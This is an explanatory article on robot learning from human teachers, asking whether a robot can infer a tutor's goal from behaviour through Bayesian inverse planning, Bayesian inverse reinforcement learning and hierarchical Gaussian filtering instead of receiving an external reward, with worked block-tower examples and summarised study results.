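# Inferring a human teacher's intentions from behaviour in robot learning, and whether this can replace an external reward

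## What would it mean to teach a robot a task without a reward?

Robot learning from human teachers aims to let people give a robot new abilities without programming it. The person with a task in mind is the tutor, and the robot is the learner. Robots that learn by trial and error usually depend on a reward, a score that measures how well an attempt went. Some researchers instead treat the tutor's behaviour as evidence of what the tutor wants, and have the robot evaluate its own attempts against that. Whether such inference can replace a reward depends first on what "no reward" means, because information about success can reach a robot in several ways, some of them easy to overlook.

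Suppose a woman wants her robot to build a tower from a child's wooden blocks on the corner of a low table. She builds the tower once while the robot watches, takes it down, scatters the blocks and leaves the robot to try.

### What the reward does

A state describes the situation at one moment, in this case where each block lies and what the gripper holds. An action is something the robot can do next, such as grasping the red block. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and learning the task means finding a policy that reliably builds a tower.

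Reinforcement learning is the standard way to find one by trial and error. After an action the learner may receive a number, the reward, and it adjusts its policy so as to collect more. In the notation that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues use in *RoboReward* (2026), it looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robots get a single reward at the end of the attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, report that most robotic learning systems rely on such a terminal signal of success.

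Everything the learner comes to prefer goes back to those numbers. Q-learning, one of the algorithms that Najar and Chetouani describe in *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow from action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

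Here s′ is the state the robot has arrived in, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. If nobody supplies a reward, r is always zero. If the estimates also start at zero, the bracket is zero at every step and the estimates never change. Even after a year of pushing blocks around, the robot would rate a tower no higher than a heap. Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents* that without the external signal, standard reinforcement learners "would learn nothing".

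### Why a home has no reward to offer

In a simulator, a programmer can calculate the reward from the exact positions of objects. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. For the tower, the programmer could penalise the distance between the red block and the spot above the blue one, and add a bonus when the gripper is open and the blocks stay put. Both terms require the blocks' coordinates, but a robot in a living room has only camera images and its own joint angles.

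The robot must therefore work out the reward from its own sensor readings, which Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call "exceptionally difficult for all but the simplest tasks". Laboratories often avoid this problem by installing extra sensors in the room. Zhu and colleagues cite one experiment that used a motion-capture system and another that put a sensor on the door the robot had to open. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) also treats scoring a real task as a perception problem in its own right.

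Homes also differ. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, imagine a household where the red-handled knife must never go in the dishwasher because it will rust. Only the people who live there know the rule, and they are unlikely to be programmers. Chernova and Thomaz consider it an open design question how such a teacher could define a reward that represents the task accurately. Even someone who can write a reward will leave things out. In the opening example of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and keeping to dirt paths but doesn't think of lava, so the robot drives straight through it.

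Much recent work tries to replace the hand-written reward with a large model that watches the robot and scores it. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 2,831 robot episodes, and none did well across all tasks. Real robots learned better from a scoring model the team trained than from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as from human scoring. Liang and colleagues later compared 27 evaluators and found the best of them good enough to rank finished attempts. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable because they tracked how long the attempt had been running more closely than the state of the task.

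Better models may well solve the perceptual part of the problem, but somebody still has to specify the task, such as building a tower. These models evaluate behaviour against that specification, which can be a sentence, a goal image or a demonstration. When it is a demonstration, some models score how similar the robot's attempt looks, without identifying which similarities matter to the tutor.

### Copying, rating and inferring

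The simplest way to teach a robot without a reward is to have it copy a tutor. The robot records which action the tutor took in each state and trains a policy to do the same. Sigaud and colleagues object that this assumes the tutor and robot share a body and a viewpoint, and that the robot can observe the tutor's actions perfectly. The robot also has little guidance in situations the tutor never met, such as a block on the floor. Children do not seem to learn this way. Sigaud and colleagues build on a 1976 study by the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, in which a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking blocks. The psychologists saw no case of a child blindly repeating the tutor's movements.

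The tutor could instead rate what the robot does. This can work even when the tutor cannot perform the task, because people can usually still tell when someone else performs it well (*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2021). However, the tutor has to stay and watch. This approach also assumes that a person's ratings behave like the rewards these algorithms expect. That is not obvious, and Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal set out to test it in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006).

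The robot can instead try to infer what the tutor wants to achieve, then achieve it by its own means. Psychologists call this goal emulation. One way to implement it is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. *GIFT* (2026) is a recent example on a real robot arm. A language model inferred the intent behind a set of demonstrations, and the method then had to choose among objects that the demonstrations had not included. In the packing task, it correctly picked modelling clay, an art supply, over the distractors. Copying movements would not have shown which new object to pick.

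### Bayes' rule

Inference of this kind usually rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to change a belief in the light of evidence. The learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible intention before seeing the tutor act. For each intention it also needs a likelihood: how probable the observed action would be if the tutor had that intention. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the belief after the observation. For an intention g and an action a in state s,

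P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) × P(g) / P(a | s)

The left side is the posterior, P(a | s, g) is the likelihood and P(g) is the prior. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the intentions the learner considers. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) applies the same rule to reward functions, so the new belief is proportional to the likelihood of the tutor's action times the old belief.

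Suppose the robot considers only two intentions, building a row, with prior probability 0.7, and building a tower, with prior probability 0.3. The tutor then puts a second block on top of the first. Suppose a tutor building a tower would do this with probability 0.9, and one building a row with probability 0.1, perhaps to get the block out of the way. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27 for the tower and 0.07 for the row, so the probability of a tower rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If the tutor stacks a third block and the likelihoods are the same, it rises to about 0.97.

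The designer, not the tutor, supplies the likelihood and the list of candidate goals in this calculation. The likelihood is in effect a small theory of how people act when they want something. If the tutor is building an arch but the list holds only rows and towers, the rule still divides all of its probability between those two, and the robot can become very sure of a wrong goal.

### Acting on the blocks and signalling to the robot

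As she moves the blocks, the tutor also looks at the one she is about to pick up, points, and says "careful". Sigaud and colleagues divide communication between tutor and learner into a task channel, for actions on the task itself such as a demonstration, and a social channel, for speech, gaze and gesture. The learner can apply Bayes' rule to evidence from either channel. A glance at the red block is more probable if the plan involves that block, so it shifts the posterior just as a grasp would. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017) likewise treats reward as one indirect way among several for a teacher to communicate a latent intention.

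Social signals are harder to interpret than actions on the task because their meaning depends more on convention. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), the robot can detect that the tutor is pointing but does not at first know which action each gesture refers to. It relies on a reward function, a tutor's evaluations or both to learn the task and use the gestures. A robot that interprets gestures well may therefore have learned to do so from earlier rewards.

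Whether a tutor uses a social signal or acts on the task does not determine whether the tutor is judging the robot. Gaze is a social signal, but a tutor can look at something without judging what the robot has done. A tutor who takes apart two blocks that the robot has just joined wrongly is acting on the task, but is also telling the robot that it made a mistake.

### Four routes for information about success

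What matters for the question of reward is how the learner finds out whether it is succeeding. There are four routes.

| Route | What the learner has to go on | With the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| External reward | A number from outside that scores its behaviour | A program reads the block positions from a ceiling camera and returns 1 when the tower stands |
| Evaluative feedback | A tutor's judgement of what it did | The tutor says "good" after a placement |
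| Confirmation | Word on whether its guess about the intention was right | The robot asks "A tower?" and the tutor nods |
| Inferred reward | A score it computes from its own estimate of the intention | The robot decides that the tutor wants a tower and scores its attempts accordingly |

External reward and evaluative feedback differ in their source. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a reward function, which belongs to a particular environment, from evaluative advice, which comes from someone observing the learner. An algorithm can still treat both as the same kind of signal. Najar and Chetouani describe systems that turn a button press or a word of praise into a number and add it to the environment's reward. The difference still matters in a household, because evaluative feedback needs a person in the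 room.

The routes are defined by what reaches the learner, regardless of how the learner uses it. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), the learner treats "Good job" as Bayesian evidence that the teacher values the features of what the learner has just done. This uses praise more carefully than adding it to a reward total, but the teacher has still judged the learner's behaviour, so the evaluative feedback route is still open.

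Confirmation has its own row because it can let a robot find the goal without inferring anything from the teacher's behaviour, and this is easy to miss. Suppose there are eight possible arrangements of the blocks and the robot ignores the teacher's actions entirely. If it guesses at random, never repeats a guess and hears "yes" or "no" each time, it knows the answer after at most seven guesses. An experiment that confirms guesses therefore has to show that the robot did better than it would have by elimination. Confirmation can also easily become part of a practical system. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) proposes that a robot recognise the teacher's implicit intention and request clarification when it cannot, which is sensible design but still relies on outside help.

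With an inferred reward, nobody else has to judge the learner's actions. The learner sets r from its own estimate of the teacher's intention, and the Q-learning update is unchanged. Learning "without a reward" in this sense still uses a numerical reward, but the learner produces it. The children in the 1976 study suggest that people can do something similar. The younger ones could not build the pyramid alone, but they took apart correctly joined pairs less often than wrong ones, so they could recognise part of the solution before they could produce it.

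### What "no reward" can mean

Several research groups say they do without some kind of reward, but they leave out different kinds. Zhu and colleagues left out hand-written rewards. People gave their three-fingered robot hand images of the finished task, and a classifier trained on those images scored its attempts. The system produced the score itself, but people had directly shown it what success looks like, so it did not have to infer their intention from behaviour. In a simulated task with exact object positions and a reset after each attempt, the learner needed about 700,000 samples with the learned score, compared with 200,000 with the true reward.

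*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) drops the explicit reward, with a prosthetic arm adapting to its user as the motivating case. After each action the learner observes a set of signals that contains a hidden reward, and under certain assumptions it can learn to decode that reward. The learner therefore still receives a judgement of every action, but it has to work out what the judgement is. The same is true of a task in the follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022), in which an agent displays its guess at the number a person has in mind and must decode the person's judgement of whether it matches.

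A learner can also appear to need no reward because the evaluative feedback came earlier. In the simulations of *Value Internalization* (2024), feedback from a caregiver trains an internal model of reward, which maintains the learner's behaviour after the caregiver has gone. Someone who observed only the later period would see no evaluative feedback, even though earlier feedback had taught the behaviour.

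Some agents reward themselves for reaching goals that they have set. IMAGINE, which Sigaud and colleagues discuss, is given descriptions of what it has done, such as "you grasped a red rose", and learns from them, without any external reward, to recognise when it has reached such a goal. But in its experiments the agent pursued only its own goals and was never given a tutor's task. Sigaud and colleagues also describe an agent that looks where its tutor looks and tends to act on whatever it is looking at. The tutor can steer it to the intended behaviour with no additional external reward. However, this agent has no representation of a goal, so it cannot check whether it has succeeded.

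The question about replacing reward therefore has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is whether a learner can acquire a tutor's task without external reward if the tutor can still judge its attempts or confirm its guesses. Xie and colleagues already answer yes for a restricted setting. The strong version removes external reward, evaluative feedback and confirmation throughout training, so the learner has only the tutor's behaviour and whatever score it can compute from that.

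In a fair test of the strong version, researchers may count successes for their own records, provided the count never reaches the learner. If they train twenty learners and keep the one that builds the most towers, they have used an external reward to select it. A designer's list of candidate intentions is a milder form of help because it narrows the task without scoring any attempt, but it can make an inference look much harder than it was.

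The strong version also removes the usual protection against a wrong guess. A learner that mistakes the tower for a row will count a neat row as a complete success. Liang and colleagues cite a related failure in learned reward models, where training a policy against a fixed model can raise both the success rate and the rate at which the robot handles the wrong object. Without any external evaluation, only more of the tutor's behaviour can correct a learner that has guessed wrong.

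## How can a learner work out a tutor's goal from the tutor's actions?

To apply Bayes' rule to the block tower, the designer had to specify the probability, 0.9, that a tutor building a tower would stack the second block. No designer could specify such a probability for every goal, arrangement of the blocks and possible move. In inverse planning, the learner calculates these probabilities by assuming that people mostly choose actions that serve their goals. It works out which actions would make sense for each goal, then finds the goal that best explains what the tutor did.

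### From plans to probabilities

The learner starts with a list of candidate goals, which in the simplest version are states the tutor may want to bring about. It plans for each goal as though the goal were its own, to work out how useful each available action would be to a tutor with that goal. It converts these values into probabilities of the tutor taking each action, then uses the probability of the action the tutor took to update its belief about the tutor's goal. The learner repeats the scoring and the update each time the tutor acts.

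Planning requires a model of the environment, which predicts what each action will do, and a way to score plans. The score commonly subtracts 1 for every step until the tutor reaches the goal, so the best plan is the shortest. Let Q_g(s, a) be the expected total score from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for goal g. Q-learning estimates the same kind of quantity from rewards, but here the learner computes it from the environment model, once for each goal, so nobody has to send it a reward.

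The Boltzmann rule turns these values into action probabilities:

p(a | s, g) ∝ exp( β Q_g(s, a) )

Dividing by the sum of these terms over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the tutor picks the better action. Suppose she has two options, one of which is a detour. With β = 2, she would take a detour of one extra step about 12% of the time and one of two extra steps only about 2% of the time. With β = 0.5, she would take the two-step detour 27% of the time, and with β = 0 she would choose at random. A learner that assumes a high β will almost rule out a goal after seeing the tutor make a single detour from the route to it, while a learner that assumes a low β needs to see many such moves to become equally sure.

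After n actions, the posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of each action in turn:

P(g | s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × p(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × p(aₙ | sₙ, g)

This product assumes that the tutor keeps the same goal throughout, and that her next action depends only on that goal and the current state. It has no term for the result of each action. Shon, Grimes and colleagues (2004) explain in *A Probabilistic Framework for Model-Based Imitation Learning* that once the learner knows the action, the result carries no further information about the goal, because the environment responds in the same way whatever the tutor wants. If a block slides off the tower, the tutor's choice to put it there is evidence of her goal, but the slide is not, because it depends on friction.

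Suppose the learner considers three goals equally likely: a tower, a row, and an arch with legs two blocks high. The tutor puts the blue block on the red one, a sensible start to either the tower or the arch. Then she puts a third block on top.

| Goal | Prior | Probability of first move | Belief after first move | Probability of second move | Belief after second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
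| Arch | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Row | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first move makes the row much less likely but doesn't help the learner choose between the tower and the arch, since it was equally probable under both. The second move favours the tower, because a tutor building an arch would more likely have started the other leg. Only the ratios between the probabilities matter, so if the second move had been ten times less probable under every goal, the learner would end with the same beliefs.

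### Do people read actions this way?

A tutor who interprets other people's actions by something like inverse planning may well expect a robot to do the same. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether adults' judgements match the predictions of inverse planning. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. In each of the 99 stimuli, the animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

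Another 16 people saw the longer path first, then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the last experiment, 23 people saw one to four example paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

The team compared the average ratings with three inverse-planning models, which differed in what a goal could be, and with a simple heuristic that assumes the goal is probably whatever the alien last moved towards. The table gives the correlations, cross-validated to guard against a model scoring well only because the team tuned its parameters to the data.

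| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0.97 does little to support inverse planning over the heuristic, which reached 0.96 without any planning. The two agree on most paths because an agent walking straight to its goal is also always moving towards it. Better evidence comes from trials with a gap in the wall, at moments when the latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. If the alien had gone around the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An alien heading for B would have saved time by going through the gap. The heuristic gave the two goals nearly equal probability, while all three planning models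 gave A a higher probability. An observer has to consider the route the alien did not take to reach this conclusion, and planning for each goal provides that route.

The route predictions distinguish the models more clearly. When several paths from different starting points bent through the same square, people inferred that the alien meant to visit that square and predicted that it would do so again. A model with one fixed goal always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model and the heuristic had to be extended to make any predictions, and they explained each bend as a change of goal and predicted more such changes.

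No single model matched the participants' ratings best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues therefore calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using the human ratings. In all three experiments, the model that explained the movements best also matched the participants best. This suggests that people work out what kind of goal an agent has as well as which goal it is.

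However, these experiments measured what observers expect of an agent, using paths that the researchers had designed. A robot learner needs to know how a tutor really behaves, which could be messier. Baker and colleagues suggest that people's mental models of action may be simpler than real action, much as their intuitive physics is simpler than real physics. The participants also knew that the dot had a goal, and in the first two experiments they could see every possible goal marked on the screen. A household robot might lack this information.

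### Acting on the inferred goal

A robot that has recognised the tutor's goal still has to reach it. In *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, Verma and Rao (2005) use one model for both tasks. A graphical model is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which, and standard algorithms can estimate any unknown variable from the known ones. At each time step, their model has variables for the learner's state, a possibly noisy observation of that state, the action and the current goal, which is again a state. Another variable, "reached", equals 1 when the learner's state matches the goal. The learner can plan by fixing the goal and solving for the actions, or infer a teacher's intention by fixing the teacher's observed positions and solving for the goal.

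The learner first practises alone in a seven-by-seven maze, where its moves sometimes misfire. It picks a starting square and one of three goals, computes the most probable sequence of actions leading to that goal, and carries it out. At the beginning it also tries many random sequences. Every attempt improves its estimate of what each action does, but it updates its policy for a goal only when it reaches that goal.

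The training therefore does use information about success, because it checks whether the learner has reached the goal. But the learner chose the goal and does the checking, so nobody else scores it. Checking is very easy in the maze because a goal is one of the squares. A robot practising with blocks would have to recognise a finished tower in its camera images, which is the same perceptual problem that makes rewards hard to write.

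When a teacher appears, the learner uses its own policies as the likelihoods, in effect assuming that the teacher would act as it would. In Verma and Rao's demonstration, the observations of the teacher were noisy, and the teacher took a detour and stopped short of the goal. The learner still settled on the right goal and walked there without the detour. A learner that copied the movements would have repeated the detour and stopped early too. The researchers had in mind an experiment in which infants of about 18 months watched an adult try and fail to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, and then pulled it apart themselves.

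The learner need not wait until it is certain. In a second demonstration it moves at the same time as the teacher, who is out of sight for several steps. It weights the action that suits each goal by the current probability of that goal:

P(a | observations) = Σ_g P(a | g, observations) × P(g | observations)

While the teacher was hidden, this kept the learner moving towards the area of the likely goals, and the learner caught up once the teacher reappeared.

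These are illustrations on individual paths, with no human teacher and no success rate over many demonstrations. They do show that a learner's own practice can replace examples of the teacher pursuing each goal. Shon and colleagues had earlier used four demonstrated paths to estimate how an instructor acts for each goal. The true goal stayed probable throughout a 47-step test, but another briefly became more probable, which they put down to having so few examples. Verma and Rao instead have the learner practise reaching every goal, but they expect that a humanoid robot, with its many joints, would need an extremely large number of trials.

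### From goals to reward functions

A single goal state cannot express everything a tutor may want. She might want the tower, but want even more that nobody knocks over the glass beside it, and she might mildly prefer the heavy blocks at the bottom. A reward function can represent all of this by assigning a number to every state. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore treat the intention as a whole reward function R and infer a probability distribution over reward functions:

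P(R | s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ) ∝ P(R) × p(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × p(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The probability of each action follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values computed for the reward function R. The result has to be a distribution over reward functions because several can fit the same behaviour. The prior can include general knowledge about tasks. For example, if most states probably do not matter, the designer can choose a prior that concentrates the rewards near zero. In simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have related rewards, and got better estimates than with priors that treated each state separately.

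The learner then has to choose actions without knowing which reward function is right. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can do this without finding a separate policy for each one. It can average the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probability, and find the best policy for the average. This policy minimises the expected loss because the total value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. The learner can also use this inferred average reward to score its own actions.

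The posterior is hard to compute. With three candidate goals, the learner makes three plans, but there are far too many reward functions to check one by one. A world of only 16 states, with ten possible values per state, has 10¹⁶ of them. The standard approach is therefore Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. To decide whether to take a step, the algorithm must compute how probable the tutor's actions would be under the new reward function. That probability depends on the Q-values, which depend on everything that may happen after each action. Each step can thus require solving a complete planning problem, and a useful sample takes thousands of steps.

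Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by changing the rewards only slightly at each step and storing the best policy so far. It plans again only if the new rewards make some other action better, and it starts from the old policy, which usually needs little correction. Restricting the reward functions also reduces the work. In the sorting task of *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how far an object is from a bin and whether their colours match, so the learner has only a few weights to infer. This works if the designer has thought of the features that matter to the tutor. Neither measure removed the problem, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still attributes the large amount of computation in such inference to the planning inside each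 sample.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were simulated agents that acted well but imperfectly. One had stopped learning before it found the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function, and it produced better policies. It also coped with the short-sighted expert, which is encouraging because that expert's errors were systematic, while the Boltzmann rule assumes random ones. But no person gave a demonstration, and the learner knew exactly how each environment worked.

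### Starting from the Q-values

The costly step runs from rewards to Q-values. The opposite direction is cheap. If the learner knows the optimal Q-values, it can read off the reward with one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the states s′ that may follow, and the maximum is over the actions available in each state. Suppose that placing a block has a Q-value of 8, the best continuation is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The reward for placing the block must then be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1, a small penalty for an action that leads to a valuable state.

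*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this asymmetry, as several earlier methods did. Its method, QVIRL, represents the learner's uncertainty about the Q-values directly and derives the uncertainty about rewards from it. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers used to calculate how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. Together these outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values.

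The correlations between Q-values are essential. Adding the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state leaves the tutor's choice probabilities unchanged, so a learner can infer differences between Q-values from a demonstration much better than their absolute level. Q-values along a path also depend on one another, since each includes the value of what comes next.

Training seeks Q-values that make the demonstrated actions probable under the Boltzmann rule, averaged over the uncertainty, and balances this against keeping the distribution of rewards they imply close to the prior. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian. The method uses variational inference, meaning that the learner adjusts a simpler distribution to fit the exact posterior as closely as it can instead of drawing samples from it. The learner does not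 have to solve the planning problem again for each proposed reward function.

The approximation could have made the learner overconfident. To check, Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8×8 grids, small enough for a slower sampling method to provide a reference posterior. In each grid, the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward for 90.1% of states, close to the 90% expected from well-calibrated intervals, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, policies based on QVIRL's average reward scored 70.8, compared with 75.4 for the reference method.

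Bajgar and colleagues then tested QVIRL on two Atari games. The learner saw only greyscale screen images and received 20 demonstrations of each game. They describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning to train from raw pixels.

| Method | Pong, average score | Space Invaders, average score |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |
| IQ-Learn, a single estimate of the Q-values | 20.0 | 740 |
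| Copying the demonstrated actions | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |

QVIRL roughly matched IQ-Learn, a strong method that does not represent uncertainty, and in Pong plain copying was almost as good. The result therefore mainly shows that a learner can now keep a distribution over rewards in settings as large as these games, where that used to be impractical. No reference posterior exists for the games, so it is unknown whether the distribution is as well calibrated there as in the small grids.

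When the learner can ask for more demonstrations, it can use this uncertainty to decide which ones to request. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, the learner chose the situations from which the expert should continue, and choosing them by its own uncertainty worked substantially better than choosing at random. These requests give the learner only more of the tutor's behaviour, so this still counts as the strong version of learning without a reward.

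In the games, too, the learner received no score during training, but rewards still shaped the experiment. The demonstrators were programs that had learned to play from the game's own reward, and the researchers set the width of the prior to match the typical size of the true rewards. They also gave the learner the β that had generated the demonstrations, which nobody can look up for a human tutor. When they deliberately supplied wrong values in grid environments, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability was generally safer than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, underestimating it even gave the best results, presumably because this kept the learner from reading too much into each action.

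QVIRL also assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir do explicitly, that the expert pursues one reward function throughout. Real collections of demonstrations rarely come from one uniform expert, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* warns that fitting a single reward to a mixed collection yields "an average that represents nobody". The same problem can arise with one tutor whose goal changes. If she finishes her tower and then starts putting the blocks back in their box, the learner will look for a single reward function that explains both building and dismantling.

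## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model follow intentions that change?

A tutor who finishes her tower and starts putting the blocks back in their box has changed her goal, and a learner can follow her only if its model allows for such changes. The changing-goal model that Baker and colleagues tested does this with a constant probability that the goal changes at any step, which someone has to choose. If the probability is too low, the learner will treat the first block in the box as a slip and keep assuming for several more moves that the tower is the goal, whereas if it is too high, the learner will doubt a steady tutor's goal every time she fumbles. The right value differs between tutors and can shift within a session, so the learner would do better to estimate it from what the tutor does.

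A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate a person's intention together with its volatility, the rate at which it changes. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) tested whether people do something similar in a game where one man advised another and sometimes had a reason to mislead him. They used the hierarchical Gaussian filter, an algorithm that keeps running estimates of several changing quantities and corrects them after each observation. The intention in this model is how inclined the adviser currently is to help, rather than a goal state or a reward function.

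### Three hidden quantities

On each trial of the game, the player predicts whether a lottery will come out blue or green, and the adviser recommends one of the colours. The filter describes the player's beliefs about three quantities.

The accuracy of the current advice, x₁, is 1 if the recommended colour comes up and 0 if it does not. The adviser's tendency to give accurate advice, x₂, can be any number, and a sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

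P(x₁ = 1) = s(x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x₂))

A tendency of 0 means that the advice is right half the time. At 1.1 it is right 75% of the time, and at −1.1 only 25%, which describes an adviser who usually misleads. The tendency drifts from one trial to the next, and the volatility, x₃, determines how far. In trial k,

x₂⁽ᵏ⁾ ~ N( x₂⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, exp(κ x₃⁽ᵏ⁾ + ω) )

x₃⁽ᵏ⁾ ~ N( x₃⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, ϑ )

where N(m, v) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. The player therefore expects the adviser to be about as helpful as he was a moment ago, give or take an amount that depends on x₃. The exponential keeps the variance positive.

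Three parameters describe how a particular player learns. The baseline ω sets how much the player expects the adviser's tendency to move when the volatility x₃ is zero. The coupling κ sets how strongly the volatility affects that expectation, and with κ = 0 it has no effect. With κ = 1 and ω = −3, for example, a volatility of 0 adds a variance of 0.05 per trial, while a volatility of 3 adds 1.0. The parameter ϑ sets how quickly the volatility can change.

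Each level in this hierarchy governs how fast the level below it changes, unlike in a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. In *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014) extended the scheme to any number of levels, so the volatility can have its own volatility. They also multiplied the variance by the time since the last observation. A robot using this version would become less sure of its tutor's intentions the longer it went without observing her.

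### One piece of wrong advice

Exact Bayesian updating of all three beliefs would require integrals that are too slow to compute on every trial. The filter instead approximates the beliefs about x₂ and x₃ by Gaussians, each with a mean μ and a precision π, which is one divided by the variance. The updates then take a common form:

change in μᵢ ∝ ( π̂ᵢ₋₁ / πᵢ ) × δᵢ₋₁

Here δᵢ₋₁ is the prediction error at the level below, π̂ᵢ₋₁ is the precision of the prediction made there, and πᵢ is the precision of the belief the learner is correcting. An error changes the belief more when the prediction was precise and the belief is imprecise.

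For the adviser's tendency the numerator drops out, because accuracy is either 0 or 1. Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, write out the update in full. Let u be 1 if the advice turned out right and 0 if it turned out wrong, let p = s(μ₂) be the accuracy the player expected, and let v = exp(κμ₃ + ω) be the variance that volatility adds. Then

μ₂ ← μ₂ + (u − p) / π₂

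π₂ = 1 / (old variance + v) + p(1 − p)

Suppose the player's belief about the adviser's tendency has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.5, so the player expects the advice to be right 75% of the time. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the prediction error is −0.75. The player's resulting loss of trust depends on how changeable the player already thought the adviser was.

| Step | Steady adviser, v = 0.05 | Changeable adviser, v = 1.0 |
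|---|---|---|
| Variance just before the result | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| Precision after the result | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Change in the mean | −0.37 | −0.88 |
| New mean | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Expected accuracy of the next advice | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The same mistake costs the changeable adviser more than twice as much, because the player's older observations of him may no longer apply.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from prediction errors, has no such flexibility. It keeps one estimate V of how good the advice is and corrects it by a constant fraction α of the error:

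V ← V + α(u − V)

Matching the two columns of the table would require an α of about 0.10 for the steady adviser and 0.26 for the changeable one, but the model has only one value for the whole game. A player with a low α would be slow to notice that a helpful adviser had turned against him, while one with a high α would overreact to honest mistakes.

The filter also uses the result to revise the volatility. The relevant error compares how uncertain and how far off the player turned out to be with the variance he had predicted:

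δ₂ = ( new variance + (change in μ₂)² ) / ( old variance + v ) − 1

For the steady adviser, wrong advice gives an error of +0.16 and right advice gives −0.07. If the adviser is right three times in four, these errors roughly cancel out and the estimated volatility stays about the same. A run of wrong advice raises it. The size of the correction also depends on how much of the predicted variance came from volatility, which is 9% for the steady adviser and 67% for the changeable one. This makes sense because a player who is unsure of an adviser mainly because they have seen little of his advice should not conclude much from a surprise.

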